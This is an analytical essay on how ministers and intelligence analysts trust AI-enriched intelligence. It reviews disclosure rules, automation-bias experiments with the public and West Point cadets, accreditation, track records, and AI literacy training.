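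Chen and colleagues found that simple labels raised general trust in AI most among light internet users, while added detail worked better for heavy users. This gives some support to letting readers choose how much detail they see. But the study had only 54 usable questionnaires across three groups and tested many outcomes, so some of its results may be due to chance.

Neither experiment supports the CETaS interviewee's fear that describing a tool gives it undue weight. In the news experiment, more detail never raised trust much and sometimes lowered it. Readers also checked the sources of political articles more often, the opposite of discarding other evidence, but they said their main reason was interest in the topic.

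The interviewee could still be right about ministers. Participants in these experiments had no competing human source to neglect, and none of the disclosures described an impressive method or gave an error rate. A fairer test would give officials an AI finding and an embassy report that contradicts it, vary how much detail they get about the AI, and record which source they follow.

### Has anyone issued official guidance?

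PHIA does not appear to have published the guidance that Hughes and colleagues wanted on when to tell readers about AI and how to describe its limits. The UK government's explanation of uncertainty doesn't mention AI, and its web page listed no updates as of June 2026.

The UK government allows individual assessment organisations to develop and expand on PHIA's common standards, so they may have their own rules on disclosing AI use. If those rules differ, a minister could misread a paper that doesn't mention AI, because one organisation might omit it only when its role was trivial, while another might never mention it. Hughes and colleagues wanted guidance to be consistent across organisations for much the same reason.

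American rules cover part of the problem. The 2024 framework that requires a warning applies only to analysis based solely on AI outputs. In December 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, adopted a standard on citing open sources. Federal News Network reports that it covers how officers should cite AI-generated reporting and AI services, including classification models and generative AI. According to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*, the standard concerns publicly available information, commercially available information and open-source intelligence, so a machine translation of a secretly intercepted call would apparently fall outside it. Even where the standard applies, a citation can show that AI contributed without showing how much the judgement depends on it.

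An older American rule may be more useful to policymakers. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* strongly encourages analysts to include "source summary statements", which give readers an overall assessment of the sourcing. An analyst could use one to explain that the main finding came from a classifier and that no other source supports it. But according to a list published by the Federation of American Scientists, the directive and the American analytic standards both date from January 2015, long before agencies had large language models. ODNI's later directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, leaves analytic bias to be handled under those standards.

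None of these rules appears to set a general threshold for telling a policymaker that an all-source judgement depends on AI. Congress may ask for more. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has one section on improving the intelligence agencies' AI policies, standards and guidance, and another on clearly labelling AI outputs used in targeting. The bill was not yet law in August 2026, when the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* recommended passing it. Labels in targeting work would mainly help the people who select and check targets, and might never reach a cabinet member who reads only the finished assessment.

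## Does knowing more about AI make trust more accurate?

People who know a lot about AI may be better at resisting its mistakes, but neither of the two main experiments shows that their knowledge is the reason. In one, people with a little knowledge of AI changed their answers on its advice more often than people with almost none or a lot. In the other, West Point cadets followed wrong advice from AI less than half as often as members of the public of similar age and education, but participants who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow it. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of AI training for ministers or senior officials.

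### Friendly or enemy aircraft?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants had ten seconds, or seven in harder rounds, to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more. In most of these ten, after participants answered, an adviser recommended an answer, and they could keep their own or switch. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and participants read that it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so about half of it was wrong.

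People show automation bias when they give up a right answer because the algorithm recommends a wrong one. If they keep a wrong answer despite good advice, they may be showing algorithm aversion, or may just be sure of their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people switched, whether or not switching helped them.

They also scored each person's background in AI, combining a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of switching after advice from an algorithm. This rose to 25 per cent for those with intermediate scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They describe the most knowledgeable group as more balanced in its use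 of advice.

A low switching rate doesn't show that trust is balanced, because people who switch less also reject more good advice. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in the practice rounds. When their first answer was wrong and an algorithm corrected it, their final accuracy rose with AI background, from about 50 per cent among those with the least to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. However, only 25 participants got both quiz questions completely right, so there were few people at the top of the scale.

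### How the cadets compared

*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. It compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Share of easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
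|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch in response to correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores.

The real difference may be larger. With only two possible answers, wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. If each group did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a right answer about 11 per cent of the time and the public about 35 per cent.

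The study calls the second row algorithm aversion and concludes that cadets were as prone to it as anyone else. That conclusion is doubtful, because the study appears to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the 236 cadets should have received it in about 524 rounds. The study counts 516, which is nearly all of them. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. The study does acknowledge that it can't distinguish distrust from confidence in a first answer. It provides good evidence that cadets resisted bad advice, but almost none about how often they refused a correction they needed.

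The second kind of mistake can be just as deadly. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite problem in 2003, when failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Operating practice that favoured the automated settings had made the accidents more likely.

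### Training, selection or exposure?

West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and the study suggests that this education helped, while accepting that it can't prove it. The cadets did know more. Their average AI background score was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the public. But once the researchers had accounted for who attended West Point, people with higher scores were no less likely to follow wrong advice. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, it should have protected knowledgeable members of the public too. (The analysis looked for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier experiment.)

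Whether knowing more about AI makes trust more accurate may depend on the kind of knowledge. Participants had to pick out the main types of machine learning in one quiz question, and say in other questions whether they had used things like a translation app or a digital assistant. Such knowledge and experience probably would not help someone notice that an algorithm had misidentified a tail fin.

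Cadets switched about as rarely on a human analyst's advice as on an algorithm's, and the public switched nearly twice as often in both cases. The cadets' resistance to AI's mistakes may therefore be part of a general habit of sticking to their own judgement, like that of the national security professionals who discounted forecasts from every source.

Timing could also explain the difference. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time the cadets had probably seen chatbots make plenty of mistakes. According to the study, the average person's understanding of AI had changed little in between, but only a new survey of the public could settle this. The groups also differed in ways unrelated to AI lessons. All the cadets were at an American military academy, whereas the public came from nine countries. More of the cadets had studied science or engineering, and fewer than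 half of the cadets invited completed the survey.

West Point could test the effect of training fairly easily. It could teach an AI course to a randomly chosen half of a year group in the autumn and the other half in the spring, then give everyone the aircraft task at Christmas.

Even a clear result would be hard to apply to ministers. According to Defense One (2026), Horowitz thinks the cadets' training is probably not typical of today's American military, let alone of a cabinet. The cadets also had a guide that let them check the algorithm's answer in seconds, but a foreign secretary who reads that a second brigade is "likely" to reach a garrison can't compare the translated call with the recording. The experiment also tested only responses to bad advice, so it doesn't show what happens when a model fails to pass on a crucial call.

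Training may not be enough, even for people who know the technology well. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that automation bias can lead "otherwise knowledgeable users" to make obvious errors. They draw on accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and air defence systems. They recommend changes to design and working processes as well as training.

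### Building trust or calibrating it

Hughes and colleagues, in the CETaS study, recommend training decision-makers to "build their trust" in AI-enriched intelligence. The West Point results show that this is a different aim from making their trust more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in AI was 0.61 among the cadets and 0.59 among the public, but one group was more than twice as likely as the other to follow wrong advice. A survey that measured only trust would have missed this difference.

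On individual questions, the cadets were more excited about AI than the public and much less likely to find it sinister, but they were also more likely to think it dangerous. Despite their greater enthusiasm, they disagreed on balance that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

To find out whether a course calibrates trust, researchers would have to record separately how often people accept right findings and how often they accept wrong ones. The figures below are invented. A correct decision means accepting a right finding or rejecting a wrong one.

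| | Accepts right findings | Accepts wrong findings | Correct decisions if the model is 90% accurate | Correct decisions if it is 50% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 61% | 65% |
| After a course that raises trust | 80% | 50% | 77% | 65% |
| After a course that teaches people to spot errors | 70% | 10% | 72% | 80% |

The course that raises trust leaves officials no better at telling right findings from wrong ones, because it raises their acceptance of both by 20 percentage points. With the accurate model they make better decisions, because most of what they accept is right, and they do slightly better than officials who have learned to spot errors. This is a reasonable argument for the CETaS recommendation if officials are ignoring good intelligence. The argument fails when the model is unreliable, and officials who have learned only to trust AI won't notice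 that it is. The table also treats accepting a wrong finding and rejecting a right one as equally harmful, which they seldom are.

Hughes and colleagues probably don't want blind trust, since one of their research questions was how decision-makers could reach an appropriate level of trust. But a department that aimed to "build their trust" could run a course, find that trust scores had risen and declare success without checking whether anyone had got better at spotting mistakes.

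### Would briefings, accreditation or track records help?

Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests a risk in short introductory briefings. A minister who knows nothing about AI might learn just enough to reach the level at which people switched most. Their experiment can't show that this would happen, because it compared different people at one time and taught nobody anything. Still, an hour spent on three cases in which a model misled an agency would probably be safer than an hour on how neural networks learn. (Such a briefing is separate from the expert advice on a particular model that officials might get just before a decision.)

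If models were accredited, ministers would not have to judge the technology themselves. The experiments suggest accreditation would affect behaviour. Participants in the nine-country experiment switched more often when they read that an adviser had undergone extensive testing. Cadets switched nearly twice as often, which the West Point study interprets as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But an algorithm's testing mattered less to the nine-country participants with below-average trust in AI, so accreditation might do little to win over the most sceptical officials.

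The supposedly well-tested advisers were wrong just as often as the others, because the researchers had randomised the advice. Participants couldn't have known this, and relying more on a tested system is normally sensible. But the result shows that approval can increase reliance on a system even when it is no more accurate than others. An accreditation would need to name the task it covers. Otherwise, a minister could put too much trust in a model's translation of phone calls in a rural dialect because testers had approved the model for news broadcasts.

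Published track records would give readers a firmer basis for trust, provided they covered enough cases. If a model has been right 20 times out of 20, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (the upper 95 per cent confidence bound). After 100 correct results out of 100, that bound falls to 3 per cent. An agency could easily collect 100 translations for linguists to check, but it may never have 100 comparable forecasts of coups.

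A system's good record can also make people careless. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. After two years of accurate translations, a minister has little reason to question one that is wrong. She might still make fewer mistakes overall, because she would have fewer errors to accept.

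### Boris Johnson and the pandemic models

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard unusually frank evidence about Johnson's trouble with statistics and charts. After a meeting about schools on 4 May 2020, Vallance, his chief scientific adviser, wrote in his diary, "Models will not provide the answer. PM is clearly bamboozled." Courthouse News' *Boris Johnson bamboozled by Covid data, inquiry hears* also quotes a June entry in which Vallance described watching Johnson get to grips with statistics as hard work. According to City AM's *Boris Johnson was ‘bamboozled’ by Covid-19 data, Vallance tells inquiry*, Vallance said he thought Johnson had given up science at 15 and would be the first to admit it wasn't his forte.

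Johnson had trouble with subjects more basic than AI. A reader who is unsure about statistics might be alarmed to learn that the chance of an attack has doubled, without asking whether it has gone from 1 per cent to 2 or from 30 to 60. A course on machine learning would not help with that, but a short lesson on percentages might, and it would be useful for reading any intelligence paper, whether or not AI had contributed.

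The case is weaker evidence about how policymakers treat AI-enriched intelligence. Scientists can usually list and explain the assumptions behind a model of how a disease spreads, but often can't do this for a modern classifier. The diaries give one adviser's view of one reader, and don't establish whether Johnson trusted the models too much or too little. In May 2020 Johnson asked whether the government had "overdone it" on how lethal the disease was, and Vallance wrote that Johnson swung between optimism and pessimism. Nobody can know whether he would have decided differently if he had understood the charts.

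The scientific advice also had faults. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* says the inquiry's report has a passage headed "Flawed scientific advice". A prime minister who understood every graph and trusted the scientists completely would have repeated their mistakes. The UK government's response to the inquiry also refers to a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy, which one person's grasp of statistics can't fully explain.

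### What should a course teach?

Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues that analysts need to understand what AI tools produce but don't need to know how to build them. The essay, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in June, divides AI outputs into two kinds. AI-facilitated outputs are work that analysts could have done themselves with enough time, such as translating a call. AI-generated outputs reveal patterns that analysts probably couldn't have found alone, such as a link between thousands of accounts that only a model can detect.

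Analysts can check facilitated outputs by doing a sample of the work by hand, so Ellison thinks they need only modest extra training for these. They need more training for generated outputs because there may be no human version to compare them with. For generated outputs, analysts should ask whether the tool suits the question, whether its training data resemble the case, and what its output represents.

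The distinction would be useful to a minister because, without any technical knowledge, she could ask, "Could someone have checked this by hand, and did they?" But the boundary is blurred in practice, and Ellison accepts that the two kinds often occur together. Staff could in principle review all 3,000 intercepted calls and compare their choices with a triage model's, so its ranking counts as facilitated. If nobody has time to do that, the minister is relying on the model as heavily as she would on one that found something no person could.

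Ellison also says people shouldn't leave these questions to specialists, who may have a financial or professional interest in promoting the tools. That is good advice for analysts, who can spend a day on a model's training data. Ministers can't, so they have to rely on specialists and would be better served by advisers with no stake in the system. The essay doesn't test whether literacy training improves anyone's judgement.

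Some short training courses have worked for staff below policymaker level. In 2024, an expert spent 30 minutes teaching 32 American intelligence analysts to distinguish real images from AI-generated ones. Researchers tested the analysts before and after, and their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72 per cent. Most of the gain came from mistaking fewer real images for AI-generated ones, as accuracy on real images rose by 14 points. The experiment was small and had no untrained group for comparison, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Some of the clues the expert taught may also have disappeared as image generators have improved.

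The closest evidence for national security officials is that two minutes of training improved their probability estimates, but that training wasn't about AI. Researchers could adapt the image experiment for ministers by replacing the pictures with short intelligence findings, some of them wrong, and scoring ministers separately on the right and wrong ones. Persuading ministers to take the test would probably be harder than designing it, because some would fail and the results might leak.
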